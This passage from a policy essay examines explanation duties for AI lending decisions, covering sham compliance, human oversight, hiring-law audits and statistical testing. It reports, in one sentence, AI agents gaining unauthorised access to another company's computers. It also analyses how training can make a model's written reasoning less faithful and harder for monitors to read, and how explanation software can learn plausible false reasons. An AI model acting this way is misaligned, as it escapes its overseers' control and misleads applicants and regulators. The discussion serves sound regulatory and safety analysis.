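*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, by contrast, reports that boosted trees lead on credit benchmarks. Both findings can be right, because a difference that looks trivial to a researcher may matter a great deal to a bank. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, one percentage point of error means 1,000 wrong decisions. Some of these are loans that go bad, which the lender notices, and others are refusals of people who would have repaid, which it never hears about.

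The market is a poor guide to who is right because, as Rudin points out, a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if its customers discovered that three rules are enough. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require a firm that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Even that requirement would have put a number in the last row of the table. Rudin warns that the ban, if applied too broadly, could deter firms from using machine learning where it would help people.

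*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) already advises developers to prefer readable models whenever performance allows. For financial scoring, it suggests using rules, or factors that can each move a score in only one direction, partly because of regulation. The paper is guidance from a Canadian research institute and doesn't show how many lenders follow it.

Short models also use fewer entries, so an applicant's file is less likely to contain a mistake. Accuracy tests on clean data don't measure this advantage. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of files with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 11 percent of files with twelve. An applicant can also check twelve entries herself.

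Another drawback is that people adapt to them. Some of the people in the vzbv report felt they had to avoid changing banks or phone companies to protect their score. Rudin responds to worries about gaming by arguing that raising a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. Staying with an overpriced bank doesn't make someone more creditworthy, so this argument works only if the designers chose the criteria well.

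### Why the argument doesn't carry over to text

Rudin's claim is about tables whose columns people have already made meaningful. The lender in version B starts with a bank statement, an employer's letter and a paragraph in the applicant's own words. A short list of rules about single words would be easy to read but nearly useless, because "overdue" means one thing in "my rent is overdue" and another in "my promotion is overdue". A model has to learn what the words mean together, and nobody can read what it has learned.

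Rudin sees a similar difficulty with photographs, where deep learning far outperforms other methods and rules about individual pixels make no sense. Her group built a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, so it might identify a sparrow because its head resembles one in a training picture. The network was about as accurate as those it was derived from. However, identifying birds is a much narrower task than reading a loan file, and language models also have to generate text.

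The lender can get some of the benefit by splitting the work. A language model reads the file and fills in a form (permanent contract: yes; rent paid late: twice), and a points table turns the form into a decision. How the model reads the file is as opaque as before, but anyone can now compare its entries with the documents. The form has no box for religion, and although the sentence about religion could still affect how the model fills in the other boxes, the applicant would have a specific entry to dispute. The lender loses any information the form's designers didn't think to include, and using that information was a large part of the reason for choosing a language model.

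### Language models designed to be readable

Some researchers are trying to make the language model itself readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code at OpenAI, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Weights are the parameters that connect one part of the network to the next, and after each training step the researchers set all but the largest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left, so each neuron had only a few connections for a researcher to follow.

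They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. In the quotation-mark task, 12 components and 9 connections remained. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another registers which mark opened it, and an attention layer carries that information to the end of the quotation.

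An explanation like this would satisfy a law that requires explanations. The model can still do the task when the researchers delete everything except these few parts, and it fails when they delete only these parts. The method also let them predict mistakes. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the text so far, so the researchers expected it to make errors on a very long list, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the surviving weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

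Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of comparable ability. If an ordinary model reads a loan file for 2 cents, a sparse one would cost 2 to 20 dollars, which a lender could afford on a 5,000-dollar loan. But if the same ratio held for training, a 100-million-dollar run would cost 10 to 100 billion dollars, and no developer would pay that to improve lenders' letters. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading ones. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also chose the three mechanisms they studied most closely because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

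A possible shortcut is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two. In an early test, changing the sparse model's record of which quotation mark was in use made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other one. Gao and colleagues suggest using this method for a narrow but important set of tasks, which might one day include reviewing loan files.

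In a concept-based model, developers name a set of concepts in advance, such as "stable job" or "heavy debts", and force the model's information about the file through units that stand for them. The lender can then read which concepts counted and by how much. But a unit can also carry information beyond its named concept, a problem called leakage. If religion helps to predict the training data, the "stable job" unit may carry some information about religion too, which would make its label wrong without anyone being able to tell from reading it. A model that writes open-ended text also needs more concepts than anyone can list, so designers add unnamed units, whose contributions stay unexplained.

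Legislators who hoped explanation duties would lead to readable language models can't yet point to one that does a lender's job. Gao and colleagues present their work as science and safety research, so it isn't evidence that a legal duty produces such models.

### Explanations trained to please

Improving the explanation costs much less than changing the model. Suppose the lender asks its staff to rate draft refusal letters and trains its letter-writing software to earn high ratings. A letter that cites the debt ratio gets 9 out of 10. A letter that says a sentence about religion decided the outcome gets 2 and prompts a legal review. The raters don't know what caused the refusal, so each letter gets the same rating whether it is true or false. Training therefore favours the letter about debt even when the sentence about religion was the cause.

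Any reward for how an explanation looks depends on the text and the reader, and nothing ties it to the computation the text is supposed to describe. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that directly training written reasoning to look a certain way can make it a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

Even without training anything, the lender in version A could try several reference groups for its feature attributions and keep the one whose letters bring the fewest complaints. Each letter would be defensible by itself, but the letters would still have moved away from telling applicants what they most needed to know.

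Explanation duties themselves encourage developers to distort a model's written reasoning. While only engineers read that reasoning, an embarrassing line is useful because it helps them find a fault, but it becomes a legal risk once the text goes into explanation letters. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing reasoning to users, partly because legal and reputational worries could create pressure to make it "look safe".

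It is unknown how many lenders polish their explanations in this way, and the argument rests on how training works, not on a documented case in credit. To avoid the problem, a lender could rate letters by whether their claims hold up when it reruns edited files. It would also have to mark letters down for omitting a factor the reruns exposed. Otherwise, the software would learn to write short, safe statements about debt that are true but incomplete.

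### Moving the model out of the duty's reach

A firm can also give up the regulated use, as gun makers did with new pistols in California for a decade. In lending, the evidence is thinner. Heise online reports that SCHUFA contacted its customers after the 2023 ruling that its scores can count as automated decisions, and that a few of them changed their procedures. The article doesn't describe the changes, so it's unclear whether a person now really decides, as the ruling was meant to ensure, or whether the firms changed only their paperwork, in which case applicants have lost a right and gained nothing.

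German regulators have tried to make this kind of exit less attractive. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026, restricts the kinds of data that may go into a score. Formally, it applies only to automated decisions. But Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by the country's data protection authorities, says that firms relying on their legitimate interests to score people should take the reasoning behind those restrictions into account whether or not the decision is automated. A lender that adds a loan officer to the process is therefore still not free to use whatever data it likes.

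Two other ways to avoid the duties are easy to predict, though nobody has documented them. A lender could stop using version B to refuse applicants and use it to decide whom to invite to apply. The lender wouldn't owe a letter to people it never invited, because it wouldn't have refused them, and the opaque model would have as much influence as before. A developer could also use its terms of service to forbid customers from using its model for credit decisions. Colorado requires developers to give customers information only if the system was intended for such decisions, so a prohibition that the developer never enforces might protect it while lenders keep using the model to make them.

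Withdrawing a model that decides poorly does what legislators wanted, but withdrawing one that decides well hurts applicants, such as the people with no credit history in the earlier example. An explanation duty doesn't distinguish between these cases, because compliance depends on whether the lender can explain the model, regardless of how well it decides.

### What competition would do without a duty

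The arguments so far treat explanation duties as a drawback to be weighed against better models. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) have the opposite worry. In *Suspicious Minds*, they argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that "advances in AI capabilities cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". They open with the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reports of similar incidents at other developers followed.

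Their argument is about agents that break into computers, but it also applies to loans. Readable reasoning is largely a by-product of how developers currently build language models, and few customers pay extra for it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that it could disappear if developers change the rewards used in training, or adopt designs that reason in numbers instead of words. If such a design were cheaper or more capable, a developer that avoided it would lose business to competitors that used it. A legal requirement applies to all developers, so on this view it protects readable reasoning that competition would otherwise erode.

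In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to guard against this voluntarily by measuring how readable their models' reasoning is, publishing the results, and considering them when deciding what to train and release. A developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if later training had made its reasoning harder to follow, or explain publicly why it had chosen a design without readable reasoning. They thought training on the reasoning could still be worthwhile if it made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor, whereas a rigid legal duty might forbid such training.

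The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. It is less clear that competition is the main cause, and whether a law would slow the trend is a prediction. Existing duties are poorly suited to slowing it. They mostly require the lender to send a letter, and a developer that switched to wordless reasoning would break none of the American ones. Its customers would be a little worse off than they already are, and lenders have little leverage over it. SCHUFA, by contrast, designs its own score and answers to the public for it, and it did rebuild the model. The argument from competition therefore supports duties on developers more strongly than it supports the current duties on lenders.

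## Compliance that produces explanations without explaining

SCHUFA rebuilt its score while politicians and courts were pressing for more transparency. A lender with version B could instead leave its model unchanged and send letters that look like explanations. This is sham compliance, which meets a rule's form but not its purpose. Explanation duties are easy to meet this way because applicants can't tell an accurate letter from one that is only plausible, and regulators often can't either.

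Suppose four lenders each refuse a similar applicant and write that her debts were too high. In every case, a sentence about her religion also contributed to the refusal.

- One lender reran the file with twelve different edits, none of which removed that sentence, and found that lower debts would have changed the result. Its letter lists the edits and adds that other factors may have mattered. This is honest partial compliance, since the applicant knows what the lender didn't check.
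- Another lender did test the sentence, but a software fault mixed up the results. It made an error, which it will presumably correct once somebody notices.
- A third saw that the sentence mattered and deliberately left it out, which is fraud or close to it.
- The last uses software that finds the most conventional weakness in each file and puts it in the letter. Nobody there has ever checked whether the model relied on that weakness.

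Only the lender with the letter-writing software is running a sham. Its staff aren't lying, because they don't know the letter is misleading, but they would have sent the same letter whatever the reason for the refusal. If a manager later sees test results showing the letters are often wrong and keeps sending them, the sham becomes fraud.

### Offices and policies as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to American laws against discrimination at work. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to show compliance. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which Edelman called symbolic structures. Some of these changed how managers treated people, while others served mainly to give the appearance of compliance. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued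 that judges gradually came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so that employers in effect helped set the standard by which courts judged them.

Harassment law shows how this can happen. Since 1998, an American employer has had a defense against some claims of harassment by a supervisor if it can show that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. A procedure that looks good on paper may help the employer in court even if it does little to protect employees.

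Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied Edelman's theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy statutes are also vague about what firms must do, and firms respond with impact assessments, training records and compliance software. The people who do this work may be sincere, but if a privacy officer fills in an assessment after the engineers have finished the product, the firm has a record to show a regulator without having changed the product.

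Explanation duties have the same weakness, because they require explanations to be "clear" or "meaningful" but set no test for either. A lender that can't prove its reasons are true can still show a judge an explanation policy, a chart of Shapley values and a loan officer's signature. If courts get used to accepting these, lenders will have to show only that they followed the customary procedure, and nobody will ask whether the reasons they gave were true. This isn't inevitable, since the Court of Justice insisted in CK's case on an explanation of the procedure actually used.

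### The closest box on the form

American lenders can write refusal notices on sample forms that come with Regulation B. The forms include a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of her profession. The checklist has no box for profession, but it has one for insufficient income, and an employee might reasonably think profession is mostly a guide to income.

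The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, released in September 2023, used this example and concluded that ticking the income box would probably break the law. If the checklist doesn't contain the real reason, the creditor must change the form or write that reason in the space marked for other reasons. The bureau applied this requirement even where the real reason would surprise the applicant, as it may when a model uses data from outside her credit file.

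A reason can also be accurate and still tell her almost nothing. The circular considers a creditor that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. It says that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and that the creditor would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought. In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a real company, CompuCredit, had limited customers' credit lines partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

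The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. But the circular's main point remains in the commentary on Regulation B, which says that a creditor doesn't comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed".

The bureau gave no figures, so it is hard to say how common this sham is, but the temptation is greater in version B than in version A. A lender using a scoring model at least has a list of inputs that it can match to suitable wording. A lender using a language model would have to discover that the profession mattered before it could write the word in the space for other reasons, and it can avoid that work by ticking the income box.

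### The officer who clicks accept

A lender can also add a person to the process, as Colorado's act and the EU AI Act require in some cases. If that person is a reviewer in name only, the paperwork is complete but no decisions change.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. The policies may even do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person is in charge, and the agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility for the results. Green proposes requiring institutions to justify the algorithm and provide evidence for the form of oversight they plan to use. The survey covers governments, but a lender could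 also use a loan officer's oversight to justify a faulty algorithm and avoid responsibility for its results.

Later evidence is more mixed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who reviewed court cases with and without an AI's recommendations. When the AI was wrong, assisted reviewers tended to do slightly worse than those working alone. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study of recruiters in which the more experienced ones benefited from a lower-quality AI. With a better AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, apparently because they stopped making an effort. A lender that improves its model may therefore weaken its human review.

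Judges often don't defer to AI advice. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and several other studies found that people frequently overrode AI advice. In laboratory studies such advice had a modest effect, and in one, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool and then gradually returned to their old habits.

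An override doesn't show that the review is working, either. *Man and machine* cites research on sentencing in which the defendant's race, age, employment and marital status all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. Other research found that some judges did better than the algorithm. So a regulator can't tell much from how often loan officers agree with version B. An officer who accepts 98 percent of its recommendations may be clicking through without reading them, or the model may be very good.

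Proving in court that a reviewer deferred too much would be hard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a court would need to know what the right decision was, and people may disagree about that in questions of fairness. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable form of proof for now.

A lender could test whether its officers catch wrongful refusals by planting errors in their normal work. It could take 50 old files that plainly met its policy, attach a recommendation to refuse, and mix them in with the current files, making sure that no real applicant was affected. Suppose officers approve 45 of the 50 when they see no recommendation, but only 10 when they see the recommendation to refuse. Their review is then close to worthless as a check on wrongful refusals, even if they believe they are judging independently.

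Workload is an easier warning sign to check. An officer who has to clear 120 recommended refusals in a seven-hour day has three and a half minutes per case to read the bank statement, employer's letter and page of reasoning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also lists conditions for real oversight that don't involve software. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, they must be trained on cases where it was wrong, and their careers must not suffer because overriding it slows them down.

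### Deciding that the law does not apply

The best figures on compliance with an AI transparency law come from hiring. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. They must commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The law doesn't require them to explain individual decisions.

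The employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Under the city's rules, the law applies if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. An employer that gives the score 40 percent of the weight and an interview 60 percent could therefore treat itself as exempt. If it swapped the weights, it would need an audit for the same tool.

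For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. They found audit reports from 18 and candidate notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers don't mean that 95 percent of employers broke the law. Some may have used no covered tool, and others may have sent their notices by email or posted a report where trained students couldn't find it in half an hour. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance," in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating the law. Of 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

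The students found that one employer had posted a bias audit under a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered. Other employers said they didn't rely solely on automated tools, which isn't enough for an exemption.

The published results may also look better than the full set of audits. Auditors compare groups using an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

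An employer has a good reason to keep a bad result private. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a low one doesn't violate it, but publishing one could help someone sue under other discrimination laws. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of violations would cost at most $547,500 in fines under Local Law 144, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

Even a published audit can leave out the problem. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report suggests that nearly all of these companies use applicant-tracking software (not all of which the law would cover). Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants. Suppose that in the example above another 50 people applied without stating their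 sex, and none advanced. If they were all women, the true ratio for women would be about 0.53. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for such gaps, they found that tools that seemed to pass could often have failed.

New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a report by the New York State Comptroller on enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent of which never reached the department. Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the enforcement system often relies on employers to identify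 themselves and received very few complaints. A separate state audit examined the AI that the city government itself uses, and City & State New York (2026) reported that the city depends on its agencies to declare their own tools.

Enforcement may now be getting stricter. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive commissioner, a bigger budget and a new research division, with algorithmic decisions among the priorities. The figures for 2023 to 2025 show what employers did when they had little reason to fear enforcement. Some avoided the tools altogether rather than staying silent, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

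### When a sham is the cheaper choice

An honest explanation costs a firm money, and so does getting caught without one. Let $C$ be the cost of an honest explanation for one decision, $c$ the cost of a sham, $p$ the probability that a regulator detects the sham, and $F$ the penalty. A sham is cheaper when

$$C>c+pF\qquad\text{or, rearranged,}\qquad p<\frac{C-c}{F}$$

Suppose a bank in Colorado uses a language model to decide which unpaid debts to send to collection, and sends no federal credit notice for these decisions. An honest explanation costs 200 dollars, mostly for a specialist to choose edits to the file, rerun the model and check the results. A template letter costs 5 dollars. Colorado's maximum penalty is 20,000 dollars per violation, so the bank saves money on average by sending the template if $p$, the chance of incurring that penalty, is below 195 ÷ 20,000, or just under 1 percent.

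Nobody knows what $p$ would be. The New York department found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17, a detection rate of at most about 6 percent. If a regulator with that rate examined one firm in ten, $p$ would be about 0.6 percent, and the sham would be profitable even at the maximum penalty.

The bank may face less than the maximum penalty, because firms usually get sixty days to fix a violation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the state can skip this period if it shows that the firm acted knowingly or has violated the law repeatedly. A deliberate sham would count as knowing. But if nobody at the bank ever tested the letters, the state will have trouble proving what the bank knew, so the rule gives the bank a reason not to test them.

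Honest letters take work to produce and can also invite lawsuits, for example by admitting that a sentence about religion affected the decision. A low impact ratio carries a similar risk. The table shows how much these complications matter.

| Assumption | What a sham saves per decision | Penalty if detected | The sham pays when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures above | $195 | $20,000 | 0.98% |
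| The state can prove knowledge in one case out of four, and the other firms fix the problem without a penalty | $195 | $5,000 on average | 3.9% |
| One honest letter in a hundred leads to a claim costing $50,000 | $695 | $20,000 | 3.5% |
| The state settles for an average of $100 per letter | $195 | $100 | Any value |

In the last row, the bank saves money even if the state catches every false letter. It would pay a settlement of one million dollars for 10,000 false letters, but honest explanations would have cost it almost two million dollars more than the sham ones did.

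Real firms don't decide by this formula alone, because they care about their reputation and many employees would refuse to send letters they knew were empty. In the third row, a better solution than a sham is to stop the model from reacting to religion, which would leave the firm with nothing to admit. Still, the formula explains why a firm that doesn't want to deceive anyone might keep putting off checking its letters.

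The calculation changes when an honest explanation is impossible at any price. The bank can then only run a sham or give up the model. If the model earns it 45 dollars more per decision than the next best method, a sham pays as long as

$$45>5+p\times20{,}000$$

which means as long as $p$ is below 0.2 percent. Above that, the bank does better to give up the model. A bigger penalty or more inspections will make more banks give it up, but they can't produce a single true letter.

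Under Colorado's draft rules, candour is the bank's worst option. A bank that writes "we cannot reliably say why the system chose your account" has admitted to a violation and will almost certainly face the penalty. It would face the same penalty for sending a plausible paragraph instead only if somebody checked.

### Checking the letters

The most direct remedy is for a regulator to test whether the reasons are true. It could take a sample of letters, change the factor that each one names, rerun the model many times and see whether the result moves. This is more powerful than it sounds. Suppose a lender sends 10,000 refusal letters a year and one in ten gives a false reason. If the regulator tests 30 letters, each letter has only a 0.3 percent chance of selection. But the chance that the sample includes at least one false letter is

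$$1-0.9^{30}\approx0.96$$

If the test recognises only half of the false letters, the regulator still has a 79 percent chance of catching one. The lender would have much more to fear if a false letter led to an investigation of its whole process, with a penalty for every letter the process produced, than if it led to a fine for that letter alone.

Such tests are better at catching a reason that made no difference than at finding one the lender left out, and in version B the omission may be the whole problem. Honest lenders will sometimes fail too, because researchers don't agree on a test of faithfulness. Explanation tools can also be made to give misleading results, so the regulator needs access to the model and not just the lender's charts. It also needs people who know how to use that access. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* reports that scholars have questioned whether European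 regulators have this expertise.

Outside auditors could do some of this work, but New York's experience suggests that an audit requirement achieves little unless somebody checks the audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register and a standard format, so that nobody has to search hundreds of company websites or copy figures out of PDFs. Legislators could also require a firm that considers itself exempt to file a signed statement saying why. Anyone could then see that a firm with neither an audit nor a statement on file was breaking the law, and a false statement would be fraud. Neither change would stop a lender from hiring an undemanding auditor.

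Employees often know more than regulators or auditors. The person who built the letter-writing software knows whether it ever used the model. Protecting that person from dismissal raises $p$ without requiring more inspections. American policy on this became less clear when the CFPB withdrew its 2024 circular on whistleblower protection, on the same day as the one on checklists, though the withdrawal didn't repeal the underlying statute. Whistleblowers are less useful when the company itself doesn't know whether its letters are accurate. They can report that nobody tested the letters, but without test results they can't prove the letters are false.

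### Letting a lender say that it doesn't know

These remedies discourage sham explanations. Legislators could also make honesty easier by giving lenders a lawful way to declare that no reliable explanation exists. In its letter to the applicant, the lender would disclose that a language model recommended refusal, list the data the model read, report what happened in any reruns, and state plainly that it can't identify all the principal reasons.

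A declaration should carry a condition, or every lender would make one. For example, the lender could be required to reassess the applicant with a points table and approve her if she passes. If she fails, the lender can truthfully tell her which points she lacked and that she would have got the loan with them. Suppose the reassessment costs an average of 20 dollars per refusal, including losses on loans that version B would have refused. That is 15 dollars more than a sham, so with a penalty of 20,000 dollars, the sham is cheaper only if the detection rate $p$ is below 0.075 percent. When the alternative to a sham was an honest explanation at 200 dollars, deterring the sham required a detection rate thirteen times as high.

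Existing law mostly doesn't let a firm declare that it can't explain its system. Nannini reports the view of the legal scholars Selbst and Powles that, under the GDPR, a firm may not lawfully deploy a system it can't explain. The worry behind this position is serious, because a right to declare ignorance would reward firms for staying ignorant. A lender that could explain its decisions for 200 dollars would rather pay 20 to declare that it can't, and a developer would have less reason to build better tools.

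A legislature could limit the option, as with a feasibility clause, to lenders whose language models serve applicants materially better. It would also have to keep the separate ban on discrimination in full force and require tests on paired files, since lenders could otherwise easily use a declaration to hide a model whose decisions depend on religion. Applicants with no credit history would gain least, because most of them fail the points table too. They would receive true reasons from the points table but still wouldn't learn why the language model, which was supposed to serve them better, had turned them down.

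## Performance standards or mandated mechanisms

The remedies for sham compliance all assume that the lender must explain its refusals, and they try to make those explanations honest. Legislators could instead drop this mandated mechanism and set a performance standard, such as a limit on the share of applicants the lender wrongly refuses.

American presidents of both parties have favoured performance standards. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that Bill Clinton told agencies to specify objectives instead of methods. George W. Bush's regulatory office called performance standards "generally superior", and Barack Obama kept that preference.

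Some critics of AI laws also want performance standards. ITIF, an American technology think tank, proposes in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) replacing the part of Korea's AI Basic Act that contains the explanation plan. Each ministry would set measurable outcomes for AI in its field, and the national measurement institute would design the tests. ITIF argues that paperwork shows whether a firm followed the steps, not whether its system is fair or reliable. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) likewise recommends replacing rigid provisions in the EU AI Act with performance-based criteria. It lists "vague compliance" and "calculated non-compliance" among the ways firms adapt to the Act.

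The case for performance standards runs as follows:

1. What the law cares about is how the lender treats people, and explanations are only a means to that.
2. A regulator can measure how the lender treats people.
3. The lender knows better than the regulator how to improve it.
4. The lender won't abuse its freedom to choose the means.
5. So the regulator should set the result and leave the means to the lender.

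### The applicant who was rightly refused

Suppose a readable model wrongly refuses 40 applicants in every 1,000, and a language model wrongly refuses 20. Judged on results alone, the readable model is worth keeping only if more than 20 of those 40 applicants use their explanation letters to get the refusal reversed, which is a lot to expect.

If applicants are owed an explanation in their own right, whatever the results, a lower error rate can't replace it. Many people would say that an applicant loses something by hearing no reasons, even if the language model correctly refused her because she would not have repaid. She still has to decide whether to apply elsewhere, and she can reasonably expect a firm that judged her on her bank statements and a personal letter to answer for its judgment. European law supports this view, since CK's right to an explanation did not depend on showing that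 her score was wrong.

A defender of performance standards can reply that the explanation may itself be the result the standard requires. Coglianese and Lazer count disclosure as a goal when a rule is meant to inform people. The regulator would then measure whether applicants learn what they need to know, instead of checking that they received a letter. This answers most of the objection, since an applicant isn't given what she was owed if the letter is false or she can't understand it.

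A performance standard only partly protects a person's right to an explanation. If the standard requires 80 percent of applicants to receive useful reasons, a lender can comply while the other 20 percent receive none. Because the right belongs to each person, a rule that sets a rate also needs a remedy for those who don't get useful reasons, such as a fresh decision by a loan officer who reads the file. The remedy matters more when people have no alternative. A defendant can't choose another court the way a rejected borrower can try another bank, so an error rate is a much poorer substitute for reasons in sentencing than in lending.

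### How many clean tests it takes

A performance standard could require that no more than one lending decision in a thousand change when only the applicant's stated religion does. The regulator would test this on pairs of files that are identical except for stated religion and count the pairs with different decisions.

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 percent:

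$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 clean trials support the claim "below 1 in 100" with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were 1 in 100 or higher, a clean run that long would happen less than 5 percent of the time. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers for the first two rows of the table. The last column assumes every trial starts from a different real application and the lender receives 100,000 applications a year.

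| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Clean trials needed | Time to collect the applications |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | About a day |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 11 days |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | 30 years |
| Below 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 30,000 years |

A regulator could check compliance with the religion rule without any interpretability, though it would have to think of testing religion. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rates differed by 3.7 percentage points between the paired files, so at least 3.7 percent of the pairs must have received different decisions. A test on only 100 similar pairs would have had a 98 percent chance of finding at least one pair with different decisions.

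The regulator would have to compare many runs of each file, or it would attribute chance changes to religion. The trials also have to be independent and realistic. Three hundred files written from the same thirty templates may provide little more evidence than thirty trials, which can show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 10. The regulator must also count every attempt. A lender whose true failure rate is 1 in 100 has a 5 percent chance of passing a 300-trial test by luck, but if it can take the test 14 times and report only the best result, its chance rises to about 50 percent.

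A zero-failure test can also fail lenders that are within the limit. A lender with a true failure rate of 1 in 200, half the limit, would fail the 300-trial test 78 percent of the time. The regulator can fix this by running more trials and allowing a few failures.

Rare harms are a much bigger problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much one clean test should change anyone's mind. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers is about 14 times likelier if the model's rate of harmful answers is 0.5 percent than if it is 1 percent, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But the same result is only 1.3 times likelier at a rate of 0.05 percent than at 0.1 percent, so it is hardly evidence for the lower rate.

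In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose testing AI systems from outside against a fixed failure rate. A public authority would first set the acceptable rate and the range of inputs it covers, which none of the major AI frameworks has done. A statistical tool would then make many small random changes to an input, record the model's confidence in the most likely wrong answer each time, and fit a bell curve to those scores. The tail of the curve gives an estimate of failures too rare to have appeared in the test. On networks with about 300 neurons, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were off by less than 1 percent.

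The estimate depends on the shape of the curve in a range where there are no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always fit a bell curve. The tool covers only random errors, not deliberate attacks, and it needs a confidence score for each possible answer, which suits a model that classifies images better than one that writes a page about a loan.

Proposals for numerical performance standards draw on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Nobody could confirm that rate by flying, because it would take three billion hours, or 10,000 aircraft flying nonstop for 34 years. Aviation also relies on the DO-178 standard, which prescribes how developers must plan, trace and check their software. So the best-known numerical standard for complex software depends heavily on prescribed methods.

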